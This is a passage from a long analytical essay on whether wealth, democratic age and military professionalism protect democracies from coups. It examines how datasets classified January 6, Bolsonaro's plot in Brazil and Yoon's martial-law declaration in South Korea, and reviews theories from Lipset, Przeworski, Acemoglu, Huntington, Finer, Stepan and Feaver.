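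Some of Trump's allies wanted to bring in the military. Drew Kinney describes their efforts in *Forum* (2022), a debate among coup scholars by Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues. On December 1 Michael Flynn, a retired general and Trump's former national security adviser, promoted a plan to declare martial law and have troops rerun the vote in swing states. On December 18 supporters of the plan argued with White House lawyers in front of Trump about seizing voting machines. The same day, the Army's secretary and chief of staff said that the military had no role in deciding an American election. Trump never ordered the military to intervene.

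On January 6 Pence announced that he would not reject any votes. Trump told a rally near the White House to march to the Capitol, and shortly after 2 p.m. the crowd broke in. Members of Congress hid while rioters entered the Senate chamber. Trump waited until after 4 p.m. to ask the rioters to go home, and the National Guard arrived in the early evening. Congress reconvened that night and confirmed Biden's victory before dawn, although 147 Republicans voted to reject at least one state's result. Trump left office on January 20.

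### How the datasets coded January 6

The Cline Center changed its answer twice as evidence came in. Its *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021), posted two days after the attack, answered "Maybe." The researchers thought the event already met three of their five conditions for a coup, but they didn't yet know how much anyone had planned, or whether the attackers wanted to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt it. They had already ruled out "riot", which they reserve for spontaneous violence, because many participants had reportedly come armed and expecting a fight.

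By January 27, 2021, the Cline Center had reviewed court documents, videos and first-hand accounts of the storming of the US Capitol. *It Was an Attempted Coup* (2021) concludes that some groups had planned and equipped themselves for violence, and that some meant to take over Congress's power to certify the election so that Trump could stay in office. The center classified the event as an attempted "dissident coup", meaning an attempt by a small group of discontented people, who may be civilians. It added that clear evidence of involvement by the executive branch would also make the event an attempted auto-coup. In December 2022, after witnesses had testified under oath to a House committee, the center added the second label and kept the first.

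Jonathan Powell explains in *Why We Don't Call January 6 a Coup* (2023) that Powell and Thyne's definition excludes the January 6 attack because Trump was the incumbent. He compares the event to Laurent Gbagbo's refusal to accept defeat in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 and Yahya Jammeh's in the Gambia in 2016, which few people called coups.

The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs the Polity project, lists January 6 as an attempted coup. But as Powell points out, it also states that self-coups are "not considered coup events", and its list leaves out Gbagbo and Jammeh. Going by its own precedents, it would probably have left out the same events if they had happened in another country.

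Polity's downgrade of the United States is a separate judgment that doesn't measure the attack. According to the Center for Systemic Peace, the American score was already +5, one point below the line for democracy, at the end of 2020, before anyone entered the Capitol. It returned to +8 for 2021. The center's list of American codes shows that the decline was gradual, with a drop from 10 to 8 on the day of the 2016 election and another to 7 in March 2019. *USA Downgraded from Democracy to Anocracy* quotes the original announcement, which also said that Switzerland had replaced the United States as the oldest continuous democracy.

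Treisman leaves the downgrade out of his count and compares it with Polity's earlier scores. Polity's coders justified the low score for 2020 by citing Trump's purge of officials he thought disloyal, his forceful response to protests, his attacks on the opposition and his undermining of trust in elections. Treisman replies that the government screened five million federal workers for communist ties between 1947 and 1956, and about 2,700 lost their jobs, but this did not affect the American score for limits on the executive. The 2020 score for the same item was lower than the one Polity had given Zimbabwe under the dictator Robert Mugabe. Mexico's score for it rose in 1988, the year its ruling party committed massive electoral fraud.

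These comparisons show that the coders were inconsistent, but not which scores were wrong. The older scores may have been too generous. Treisman himself finds it odd that the United States scored so well when southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. Polity's current list gives the country a 9 for every year from 1877 to 1967. His reading of what followed the 2020 election is more persuasive than the comparisons. State officials resisted Trump, the courts rejected his claims dozens of times, and Congress finished its count only a few hours late.

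The center has since scored the United States at 0 from January 20, 2025, citing the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that presidents have broad legal immunity, and listed a "successful coup" on that date. That entry doesn't fit the center's definition of a coup as a forceful seizure of executive office. Trump had won the 2024 election, and he took office without force on the day the constitution sets. A count of successful coups in wealthy democracies based on this list would therefore wrongly include one in the United States.

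### Coup, self-coup or neither?

Most of the disagreement about whether January 6 was a coup attempt concerns what the people behind it wanted, how organized they were, and whether they used the force of the state.

The dispute over the aim is partly about how to define a coup. Kinney calls the attack a coup attempt because it was a bid for executive authority, while Powell objects that Trump already had that authority and was trying to keep it. Both think he acted illegally. The older meaning of the term doesn't support Powell, since a French writer in 1639 used *coup d'état* for bold acts by princes, such as Louis XIII's campaign against the Huguenots. But Powell also has a practical reason for distinguishing seizing power from illegally keeping it. Governments usually guard against coups by strengthening the incumbent against rivals, which would make matters worse if the incumbent is the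 danger.

In *Forum*, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba propose classifying acts by whether they remove a leader or keep one in power, and by how openly they break the constitution. They class the assault on the US Congress as an open violation meant to keep a president in power, like Fujimori's closing of Peru's Congress. They put Trump's pressure on the Electoral College in a less clear-cut group, which they call constitutional hardball. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, and the historian Timothy Snyder, in his 2026 opinion essay *The Next Coup Attempt*, also conclude that Trump attempted a self-coup.

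People who say the January 6 attack was neither a coup attempt nor a self-coup attempt usually argue that it wasn't organized enough. An article on the Mises Wire, a libertarian site, calls it a disorganized riot and argues that a coup needs a group of elites waiting to take over. Much of the crowd was disorganized, but juries convicted leaders of two far-right groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, of seditious conspiracy, which requires an agreement to use force against the government. The lack of elites waiting to take over is a good objection to calling the attack an ordinary coup attempt, but not to calling it a self-coup attempt, since in a self-coup the person who would benefit is already in office.

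A better objection is that Trump lacked state force. Unlike Fujimori, he had a crowd behind him rather than the army. According to Smith and Borba, Singh argued that January 6 was not a coup because Trump had summoned his supporters as a private citizen. Kinney answers that civilians can attempt coups without soldiers, and cites an attempt in Syria in July 1963 mostly by civilians. Even so, it is hard to see how the crowd alone could have kept Trump in office. His term ended on January 20 whether or not Congress had finished counting, so he also needed Pence, state legislatures or judges to give him a legal claim to a second term, and they refused.

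The case for calling it an attempted self-coup therefore rests mainly on the weeks of pressure on officials, and less on the riot. Freedom House similarly wrote that an incumbent president "attempted to overturn election results". No jury has weighed the evidence about Trump's role. Federal prosecutors charged him in 2023 with conspiring to overturn the election, but dropped the case after he won the 2024 election. On his first day back in office, he pardoned about 1,500 people charged over the attack and commuted the sentences of 14 others.

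### Brazil, 2022 to 2023

President Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, spent much of his term claiming without evidence that Brazil's electronic voting machines were open to fraud. On October 30, 2022, he lost the presidential runoff to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 49.1 to 50.9 percent. His supporters blocked highways and camped outside army bases, asking soldiers to intervene. His party asked the electoral court to throw out votes from more than half of the machines, but the court refused and fined the party.

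Bolsonaro then turned to the heads of the armed forces. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, who commanded the army, and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, who commanded the air force, later testified that Bolsonaro had discussed emergency decrees with them that could have stopped the transfer of power. Both refused to take part. Baptista Júnior said that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro he might have to arrest him, though Freire Gomes denied in court that he had threatened an arrest. Baptista Júnior also said that the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered Bolsonaro his troops, which Garnier denied.

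Federal police found evidence of a more violent plan. A general working in the presidential palace had written a document about killing Lula, his running mate and Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who headed the electoral court. He admitted writing it but called it a private thought he had shown to nobody. According to prosecutors, special forces soldiers were in position to seize Moraes on December 15 when somebody called the operation off.

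Bolsonaro flew to Florida on December 30, 2022, and Lula took office on January 1. On January 8, several thousand of Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília. The district's police did little to stop them at first. Many rioters wanted the disorder to bring the army into the streets. Lula could have called in the army under a constitutional provision for restoring order, but he put the district's police under a federal official. The police cleared the buildings by evening. When they went to arrest people at the protesters' camp outside army headquarters, soldiers kept them out until the next morning. Lula dismissed the new army commander two weeks later.

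The riot resembles January 6, except that Bolsonaro was no longer president, so the rioters were trying to bring down the sitting government, as in an ordinary coup. Powell and Thyne's definition would still exclude the riot unless soldiers or officials had led it. The definition also excludes the December plan, because its leader was in office.

Brazilian law doesn't depend on that distinction. A 2021 statute that Bolsonaro signed makes it a crime to attempt to overthrow an elected government or abolish the democratic order by violence or serious threat. On September 11, 2025, a panel of the Supreme Court convicted him by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. It also convicted seven associates, including Garnier and two generals who had been Bolsonaro's defense ministers.

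The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, held that the court lacked jurisdiction and that Bolsonaro had not gone beyond preparing a crime, although he voted to convict two of the associates on one charge. The line between preparation and attempt also matters for counting coup attempts, because the Cline Center would list a mere plan as a conspiracy and Powell and Thyne would leave it out. The majority held that the campaign against the voting system, the approach to the commanders, the assassination plan and the riot were all parts of one attempt. Bolsonaro's lawyers also complained that Moraes, an intended victim, had led the case and voted on the verdict. The full court had rejected their request to remove him.

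The panel turned down Bolsonaro's appeals in November 2025, and he began serving his sentence that month. In December Congress passed a bill to shorten the sentences. Lula vetoed it on January 8, 2026, the third anniversary of the riot, and Bolsonaro's allies promised to overturn the veto.

### South Korea, 2024

South Korea's conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced a National Assembly whose opposition majority had cut his budget and impeached several of his officials. At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, he declared martial law on television, saying that he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces". Half an hour later, the army chief issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the press under military control.

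The constitution allows martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, and South Korea was in neither. It also lets the president restrict the press and public gatherings under martial law, but not the Assembly, which can end martial law by a majority vote of all its members. Stopping the Assembly from meeting would therefore have removed the only quick legal check on the president.

Police blocked the gates of the parliament building, and some members climbed the fence to get in. Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to enter, while staff held them off with furniture and fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m. the members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. The soldiers began to leave, and Yoon announced at around 4:30 a.m. that he would comply.

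The troops deployed as ordered but carried out their other orders slowly or not at all. An officer at the command that controls the airspace over Seoul delayed the helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Yoon denies this. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he received a similar order and told the units behind him not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Others cooperated more fully. The defense minister directed the operation, and the head of military counterintelligence passed on the names of politicians to track down.

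The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, with 204 of 300 members in favor. On April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. Yoon had argued that he meant only to warn the opposition and that martial law had ended quickly without serious harm. The judges answered that it had ended quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties half-heartedly.

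In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court found Yoon guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. The judges put the greatest weight on his sending troops to the Assembly to paralyze it. The court sentenced his defense minister to 30 years in prison. Yoon and the special prosecutor both appealed.

South Korea is the clearest of the three cases. In 2024, its president used soldiers against the legislature. The country's democracy was 36 years old, and its income per person was close to $60,000 after adjusting for local prices, more than three times the 1997 threshold.

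### What a count of military coups leaves out

| | United States, 2020–21 | Brazil, 2022 | South Korea, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income relative to the threshold | More than four times | About 1.1 to 1.3 times | More than three times |
| Age of the democracy | 50 to more than 200 years, depending on the measure | 37 years | 36 years |
| Soldiers' part | Allies proposed martial law, but no order followed | President sounded out the commanders | Troops entered parliament |
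| Who refused | Vice president, state officials, judges | Army and air force commanders | Legislators, some officers and troops |

All three democracies were old and rich enough to belong to the group in which no coup has succeeded since 1950, although Brazil only narrowly qualified. In each case the sitting president stood to benefit, so a researcher who counted only attempts to unseat a sitting leader would record no coup attempt. The three countries would then appear to have remained stable, although Svolik found no decline in the danger from elected leaders as democracies age.

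In 2000 African governments adopted a declaration that classes both coups and a leader's refusal to give up power after losing an election as unconstitutional changes of government. Mwita Chacha, in *Forum*, finds that the African Union has been much firmer about coups than about such refusals. Its mediation failed when Gbagbo and Jammeh refused to leave. Rival forces arrested Gbagbo with French and United Nations help, and Jammeh left only after West African governments massed troops.

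In the three richer countries, people inside the state stopped the president without foreign troops. That is some evidence that their institutions were stronger, but the outcome was sometimes close. In Brazil, the attempt might have gone further if the army commander had answered as the navy commander reportedly did. In South Korea, lawmakers finished voting with soldiers already inside the building.

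## Does wealth itself prevent coups?

Wealthy democracies have lasted far longer than poor ones, but something other than their wealth may have protected them. In 1959, the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset made the classic argument that the richer a country is, the more likely it is to remain democratic. He thought that a rich country's government can redistribute some money without ruining anybody, so it matters less who is in power. Where losing office means a serious loss, he argued, people will do almost anything to keep it.

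### Why a fight might pay less in a rich country

Przeworski and Limongi turned Lipset's remark into a choice made by groups that compete over a country's income. The groups can accept the results of elections, which give each of them some share, or they can fight to set up a dictatorship, a fight that is destructive but gives the winner everything. Przeworski and Limongi argued that fighting is less worthwhile in a rich country because an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have plenty, and because a rich country takes longer to rebuild what the fighting destroys.

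Neither reason settles the matter. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, object to the point about rebuilding because a dictator cares about how much there is to seize, and a rich country has more. The point about the extra dollar depends on how quickly a dollar's value falls as income rises. Economists often measure well-being by the logarithm of income, which means that doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being. Someone who goes from half of a country's income to all of it has doubled their income, whether the country is rich or poor. On that assumption, the prize is worth the same in both.

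Przeworski's 2004 model looks instead at what happens to people who try to seize power and fail. Property owners lose some income to taxes under democracy. They can ask the army to overthrow it, but the army may turn against them, and then they lose their property and have to live on an average income. He also makes an assumption he calls crucial, that the defeated owners enjoy any given income less because they now have to work for it, as when a factory owner becomes an engineer in his former factory.

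An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose owners earn one and a half times the average income under democracy and three times the average under a friendly dictatorship, and a coup has a 60 percent chance of success. Their well-being is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their income to $500, a bare subsistence income, and it is 30 percent lower if they have tried a coup and lost.

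| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Owners' income under democracy | $2,250 | $22,500 |
| Owners' income if the coup succeeds | $4,500 | $45,000 |
| Owners' income if the coup fails | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Well-being under democracy | 1.50 | 3.81 |
| Well-being if the coup succeeds | 2.20 | 4.50 |
| Well-being if the coup fails | 0.77 | 2.38 |
| Expected well-being from a coup | 1.63 | 3.65 |

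The coup is worth trying in the poor country, where it yields 1.63 against democracy's 1.50, but not in the rich one. The gain from winning is 0.69 in both countries, but the loss from failing is 0.74 in the poor country and 1.43 in the rich one, because the owners there have more enjoyment to lose. Without the 30 percent penalty, the coup would beat democracy by 0.25 at every income.

With these numbers, a coup stops being worthwhile for the owners at an average income of about $4,100. Other numbers would move that turning point, so the model can explain why the risk falls with income but not why the recorded cases stop near $6,000. The owners would also leave democracy alone, even in a very poor country, if they thought a coup had less than about a 37 percent chance of success. In Chile, that chance rose sharply when General Prats resigned in August 1973, though the country was no poorer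 than the week before.

Przeworski applies the same reasoning to workers. They have little to lose from a failed revolution in a poor country but a good deal to lose in a rich one, so unions and left-wing parties in rich countries hold back their demands. Each side's restraint makes democracy easier for the other to accept.

People might also prefer democracy whatever their income. As they grow richer, the extra money they could gain from a dictatorship matters less to them, and eventually their preference for democracy outweighs it. Both explanations lead to the same predictions, and Przeworski wrote in 2005, "I cannot distinguish these two interpretations." If this second explanation is right, wealth protects democracy only among people who already value it.

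Boix and Stokes raise a different objection. If wealth makes a fight over power less attractive, it should also make dictators in rich countries more willing to hold elections, yet Przeworski and Limongi had denied that development brings about democracy. Przeworski's 2004 model provides an answer, because owners who live under a dictatorship compare the share of their income that officers extort with the share that voters would tax away, and the country's income doesn't affect that comparison. The answer is consistent, but it again depends on the special penalty for a failed coup.

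### Who would want the coup?

Other scholars focus on inequality. In their simple model of democratic taxation, everyone pays the same percentage of income and receives an equal share of the revenue. With a 20 percent tax in a country where the average income is $10,000, everyone receives $2,000. A person earning $100,000 pays $20,000 in tax, while a person earning $5,000 pays $1,000, for a net gain of $1,000. The more unequal the country, the further the typical voter's income falls below the average, and the higher the tax that voter wants.

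In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), the political scientist Carles Boix argues that the rich accept democracy when it will cost them little. This is true in fairly equal countries, or where the rich can easily move their money abroad, because a government that taxes mobile capital too heavily will lose it. Land and oil wells can't be moved, so their owners have more reason to fight democracy. Development usually brings more equality and more mobile capital, which Boix thinks is why rich countries are democratic.

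Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a similar argument in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), but they pay more attention to timing. A coup is easier to stage at certain times, such as during a recession. The majority could promise lower taxes to prevent one, but the elite knows that voters can raise taxes again once the danger has passed. Coups therefore happen when the elite has a brief chance to act and can't trust the promise.

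The evidence on inequality is mixed. *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, a conference paper by Ansell and Samuels (2015), lists several studies that found more breakdowns in unequal democracies and two that found no overall relationship. Ansell and Samuels suspect that income inequality is the wrong thing to measure. Measured inequality was low in China in 1880 because nearly everybody was equally poor. It was much higher in Britain in 1867 because factory owners, clerks and skilled workers had pulled ahead of farm laborers. They argue that these rising groups had reason to defend democracy because they wanted protection from a government run by landowners.

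Their theory therefore depends on each group's share, and especially on the strength of large landowners. Landowners had escaped taxes under the old regimes and relied on the state to keep farm wages low and stop workers from leaving. Democracy threatened both advantages.

Ansell and Samuels measure rural inequality by how little of the farmland belongs to family farms, adjusted for the share of people living outside cities. In data from 1955 to 2004, going from very low to middling rural inequality lowers a democracy's estimated chance of survival by 3.7 percentage points, and going from middling to very high lowers it by about eight more. They find no clear effect of income inequality. When they add rural inequality to a model of how long democracies last, the estimated protective effect of income shrinks by almost half, though some of the drop may come from having data on fewer countries.

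They also redo the calculation behind the 1997 finding, using Angus Maddison's income estimates. No democracy with low rural inequality fell at an income above $5,000, while those with high rural inequality fell at incomes up to $9,000. But that gap depends on only about five breakdowns, just two of them above $6,000. Maddison's figures put Argentina's coups of 1966 and 1976 in the same income bands as those two, so Argentina may account for both.

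All these theories assume that soldiers act for the rich. In a 2014 article on democracies in former colonies, Dan Slater, Benjamin Smith and Gautam Nair argued that officers there mostly seized power for themselves. They also argued that many of these states were too weak to tax the rich, so the rich had little reason to fear redistribution.

The coups described earlier support both sides. Chile, where Allende threatened the owners of farms and factories, fits the redistribution models well, but Greece does not, because land reform had broken up most of its large estates in the 1920s and the colonels acted against their own generals as well as the politicians. The rich also cannot count on the soldiers they support. Przeworski notes that some Brazilian businessmen who had welcomed the coup of 1964 became more favorable to democracy in the mid-1970s, when the generals were expanding the state's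 role in the economy.

### Do countries become safer as they grow richer?

The most serious challenge to the income finding is that it rests on comparisons between countries. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two differ in many other ways. If wealth itself is responsible, Colombia should become more democratic, and less likely to lose its democracy, as it grows richer.

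Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007) test this in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* with country fixed effects, which give each country its own constant in the statistical model. The constant absorbs everything about the country that doesn't change over the period, such as its colonial history or geography, so the model compares each country with itself at other times. The model also removes worldwide trends.

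Without the country constants, the usual pattern appears, and a 10 percent rise in income goes with a democracy score about 0.007 higher five years later, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the constants, the estimate falls by nearly nine-tenths and is no longer distinguishable from zero. In a separate test of breakdowns, income's effect on the chance of leaving democracy also disappears.

Acemoglu and his colleagues ran a simpler version of the test on Przeworski's data. They took the democracies that existed at five-year intervals between 1955 and 1990 and checked which had fallen five years later. Democracies in countries poorer than the world average fell more often. But after allowing for world trends, democracies did not fall more often when their countries were poorer than their own average for the period.

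In the companion paper *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2004) look for changes in income that politics did not cause. They use past savings rates and the growth of a country's trading partners, which change its income but, they argue, do not directly affect its politics. They again find no effect of income on how democratic a country is. Rich countries do tend to be democratic, they conclude, but the connection formed over some 500 years, as societies took different paths.

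Former colonies are their main example. Where Europeans found large populations or died of disease in great numbers, they set up governments to extract wealth. The elites who inherited these governments had much to lose from democracy and were well placed to overthrow it. Where Europeans settled in large numbers, as in North America, land was easier to acquire and assemblies limited the rulers. Among former colonies, population density in 1500, limits on the executive at independence, and date of independence together account for 63 percent of the variation in the country constants. Acemoglu and his colleagues caution that their estimates of the constants are rough, so this is only suggestive.

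If this explanation is right, wealth is more a sign of a fortunate history than a defense against coups. A country that grew rich quickly without that history, as Thailand may have, would be less safe than its income suggests.

But a fixed-effects test has trouble detecting the stability of rich democracies, which is what makes the 1997 finding striking. Switzerland was rich and democratic throughout the period, so its own constant absorbs its stability, and none of that stability counts as evidence that income protects democracy. If anything, Switzerland counts slightly against the idea, because its incomes kept growing while its democracy score, already near the top of the scale, could hardly rise. The test is better suited to showing whether a few decades of growth help a country whose regime is still unsettled than whether great wealth protects a stable one. *Income and Democracy* itself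 acknowledges that fixed effects can make errors in the income data matter more, which tends to hide a real relationship.

The estimate is also less precise than they suggest. They write that the original income effect, 0.073 on their scale, lies just outside the new estimate's margin of error. On their rounded figures it lies just inside, since the new estimate of 0.008 plus two standard errors of 0.034 each is 0.076.

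The findings also depend on which years are studied, as Boix and Stokes had already shown by extending the data back to 1850. They point out that 17 of the 20 countries with incomes above $4,000 were already democracies by 1950, so a study that begins then misses the period when most of them became democratic. In their longer data, income strongly predicts which countries adopted democracy before 1925, but it did much less to help democracies survive in that period than it did after 1945. The earlier effect is hard to measure because few democracies were rich before the Second World War, but something particular to the postwar decades may also have contributed to the difference.

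Acemoglu and his colleagues answered with data from 1875 to 2000 and again found that income had no effect on democracy once they controlled for fixed differences between countries. In a 2011 article, Boix used nearly two centuries of data and found that income does favor democracy, even after controlling for those differences and for changes over time that affect all countries. He also found that the effect is weaker in countries that are already rich and varies with the international order. These studies used overlapping records, and their opposite conclusions seem to depend on which countries and years they included.

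None of this undermines income as a predictor. In *Democratic Transitions*, Epstein, Bates and colleagues (2006) found that Przeworski and his coauthors had misreported some of their significance tests, and redid the work with a different measure of democracy. They disagreed with Przeworski's group about whether wealth helps to create democracies, but agreed that it makes democracies less likely to fall.

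### Income against its rivals

Education may explain some of the effect usually credited to income, because educated countries tend to be rich. When Boix and Stokes add a measure based on literacy and student numbers, income's effect on the survival of democracies falls by half. They treat the measure mostly as a stand-in for economic equality, since few figures on income distribution exist from before the Second World War, so the result doesn't show that schooling itself protects democracy. Acemoglu and his colleagues find no link between average years of schooling and democracy when they compare each country with itself over time. Their objection to income as an explanation applies equally to education.

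State capacity, meaning a government's ability to collect taxes, enforce laws and deliver services, is harder to separate from income. Rich countries almost always have capable states, partly because they have more to tax, and a capable state also helps a country grow rich. Slater, Smith and Nair consider state capacity the main reason some postcolonial democracies lasted. A state that can tax can also pay its soldiers and put down a mutiny.

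In Przeworski's model, each past failure of democracy in a country substantially raises the risk of another, even after accounting for income. Income also remains protective after accounting for past failures. The model's published coefficients imply that a democracy with Argentina's 1975 income and no earlier failures would have had about a 1 in 700 chance of falling in a given year. Argentina's democracy had already ended four times, in 1930, 1955, 1962 and 1966, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 50. That helps explain why the richest democracy to fall before 1990 was Argentina rather than Ireland or Spain, although the estimate is based partly on Argentina's own failures.

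How democratic a country is also matters. Epstein and colleagues call countries with Polity scores of 8 and above full democracies and those scoring 1 to 7 partial ones. About 2 percent of full democracies changed category each year, compared with nearly 10 percent of partial democracies, though some of the partial democracies became full ones. Their examples of partial democracies in 2002 include Russia and Venezuela, which later became two of the richest democracies on record to break down, both brought down by elected leaders.

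A democracy's age is the strongest rival to wealth as an explanation for why coups are rare, given Svolik's finding about the first two decades and the survival of the older democracies between the world wars. But age and income are hard to separate, because rich democracies tend to last longer.

An earlier model of Svolik's, from 2008, partly gets around this by estimating separately what makes a democracy consolidated and what helps unconsolidated democracies last. When Ansell and Samuels reran it, high average income strongly predicted consolidation. Among democracies still at risk, higher income did not clearly delay a breakdown, but faster economic growth did. This suggests that wealth does little to protect a democracy that hasn't consolidated. The result is uncertain, though, because some versions of the model that included inequality failed to produce stable estimates.

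Income therefore remains one of the best predictors of whether a democracy will survive, but nobody has shown that making a country richer would by itself protect it from a coup. We can't settle the question by looking at the richest democracies, because they have had so many advantages at once. In Ansell and Samuels's data, democracies with incomes above $10,000 account for 652 country-years without a breakdown. In 612 of those years, the country also had low rural inequality, and most of these countries were old democracies with educated citizens and capable states.

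## Do professional armies and norms of civilian control prevent coups?

Officers in old, rich democracies rarely question the right of elected civilians to command them. This could protect these democracies from coups more than their wealth does, since no coup can succeed unless some officers join it or stand aside. But some highly professional armies have overthrown governments, and it is hard to measure what officers believe except by whether they have staged a coup.

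### Huntington's bargain

The usual starting point is *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the American political scientist Samuel Huntington. The problem, as *The Civil-military Problematique* puts it, is how to have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet obedient enough to do only what they authorize. Huntington thought professionalism solved this problem. In his account, a professional officer has expert knowledge of organizing violence, a sense of responsibility to the state, and loyalty to fellow officers. The work takes a whole career, so he has little time for politics or interest in it.

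Huntington therefore advised civilians to leave officers alone in their own field, an approach he called "objective control". Under the opposite approach, "subjective control", politicians are deeply involved in military affairs. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* describes objective control as a bargain in which civilians decide policy and grand strategy but let officers run operations and tactics. In return, the officers serve whichever civilians hold legitimate authority.

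*Civilian Rumsfeld* (2007), published by the Ashbrook Center, an American educational institute, argues that Huntington exaggerated how isolated the American army was in the late nineteenth century, and that nobody can draw a clear line between policy and operations. It also argues that his theory fits the Cold War badly. The political scientist Peter Feaver, it reports, checked the signs that Huntington himself had named and found that American civilians had mostly not adopted objective control. The United States won the Cold War anyway, and its army never threatened the government.

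Many officers also wrongly concluded from the book that autonomy entitles them to insist that civilians follow their advice. Small Wars Journal (2025) quotes a summary of how officers tend to see civilian control: "No coup, no problem." By that standard, officers could block a president's policy for years and still count as obedient.

### Finer's objection

The British political scientist S. E. Finer attacked Huntington's theory in *The Man on Horseback* (1962). The German and Japanese officer corps were highly professional, and both intervened in politics. Huntington's defenders could reply that they were not *fully* professional, but that would make the theory true by definition.

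Finer argued that professional pride can itself push soldiers into politics. Officers may come to see themselves as servants of the state and look down on the current government. Hans von Seeckt, who would not defend Germany's government against the Kapp putsch, later said the army's role was to maintain the unity of the Reich against anyone who threatened it. Turkish officers claimed a similar duty to the republic. Officers may also believe that only they can judge the army's size, equipment and recruitment, and resist any government that disagrees.

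Professional soldiers also dislike policing their own people. Finer gives this as one reason for the Turkish coup of 1960, and it was also a cause of the one serious clash between soldiers and government in modern Britain. In March 1914 the government was preparing to give Ireland self-rule, and Protestants in Ulster threatened to resist by force. The commander in Ireland unwisely let his officers choose between serving against Ulster and leaving the army. Most of the cavalry officers at the Curragh camp, led by General Hubert Gough, chose to leave. Another general persuaded his own officers to obey by asking how they could expect their men to obey on strike duty if they disobeyed now.

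Gough later said he would have gone to Belfast without protest if ordered. Finer takes this as proof that even the rebels accepted civilian supremacy, the principle that elected civilians have the last word. But the officers got a written assurance that the army would not be used to force self-rule on Ulster. The government disowned it within days, yet never ordered them north.

Finer concluded that armies stay out of politics mainly because officers believe in civilian supremacy, a belief he considered separate from professionalism. He named other restraints, such as the fear of splitting the army or losing it. Costa Rica lost its army in 1948, when its leader José Figueres abolished it after winning a civil war.

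In his view, how far soldiers can go depends on a country's political culture, meaning how attached its people are to civilian institutions. Soldiers have the weapons, but they lack a recognized right to rule and cannot run a modern economy alone. Even in occupied Germany after 1945, where the population cooperated, the American army had to bring in businessmen and civilian specialists. The more complex an economy becomes, the more civilians the plotters need. This would be a reason for wealth to discourage coups apart from taxes or redistribution, and it fits Kapp's failure in Berlin very well.

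Finer did not think wealth was enough to prevent coups, because a materially advanced country may still have little attachment to its institutions. He ranked countries by political culture, with Britain and the United States at the top and countries such as Haiti at the bottom. His signs of a high political culture were strong parties and associations, orderly transfers of power and agreement about who holds supreme authority. Strong parties and associations can be observed separately from coups, but the other two signs partly describe a country without coups, so Finer's theory is open to some of the same criticism he made of Huntington's.

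### Stepan's new professionalism

Alfred Stepan, an American scholar of Latin American armies, argued in a 1973 article that whether a professional army stays out of politics depends on what its officers train for. The professional officers Huntington described prepared to fight foreign armies. After the Cuban revolution, many Latin American armies prepared to fight guerrillas at home, and their staff colleges taught that poverty and bad government produced guerrillas. Defeating the guerrillas therefore seemed to require economic development and competent administration.

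Officers at Brazil's Higher War College and Peru's Center for Higher Military Studies studied economics and politics. Many compared what they had learned with what their governments were doing and decided that they could do better. The armed forces took power in Brazil in 1964 and in Peru in 1968. Stepan, as quoted in *Origins of the “New Professionalism” of the Brazilian Military*, aimed to explain how the new ideology "contributed to the expansion of the military's role in politics." In these two countries, more education had made officers more willing to intervene, the opposite of what Huntington expected.

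*Counterinsurgency, military education, and the erosion of apolitical professionalism* (2018) compares Brazil with France, where officers returned from defeat in Indochina believing they had lost a political war. The French army set up psychological warfare offices in Algeria, and the government closed them in 1960 because it thought they had become political.

Training for internal war can't be the whole explanation. Brazilian officers had already removed governments in 1889, 1930 and 1945, and British troops were deployed in Northern Ireland from 1969 to 2007 without turning on a government in London. According to *A New Civil-Military Pragmatism in Latin America*, the region's armies now take on internal missions because elected leaders ask them to, and they use the work to argue for bigger budgets and better pay rather than to gain political power, as earlier armies did. Internal missions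 seem most dangerous where officers already doubt that civilians can govern.

### Feaver's supervised soldier

Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, makes fewer assumptions about what soldiers believe. He treats the civilian leader as an employer and the military as an employee who knows more about the job and may want something different. The employee can "work", doing the job as the employer wants, or "shirk", which in the American case includes leaking, delaying and lobbying Congress. Obedience depends on whether soldiers expect civilians to catch and punish shirking.

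Suppose a general values doing things his own way at 10 points and would lose 40 if civilians caught and punished him. He will obey if he thinks the chance of being caught and punished is above 25 percent. Civilians can raise that chance by watching him more closely, using inspectors, auditors or rival services, but this takes time and money, and the more it takes, the less they do it.

Whether insubordinate officers are punished also depends on politics. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two clear cases of insubordination. President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly challenging his policy in the Korean War. General Colin Powell resisted President Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the military, but finished his term as the country's top officer.

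The theory explains everyday disobedience better than coups. A successful coup removes the people who would have punished it, so a plotter's fear of punishment depends on whether he expects to fail. In Singh's account, that depends on what he thinks other officers will do. Supervision can help by catching plots while they are small, but civilians can weaken its effect by being lenient with plotters, as Spain's were before 1981.

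### The best numbers available

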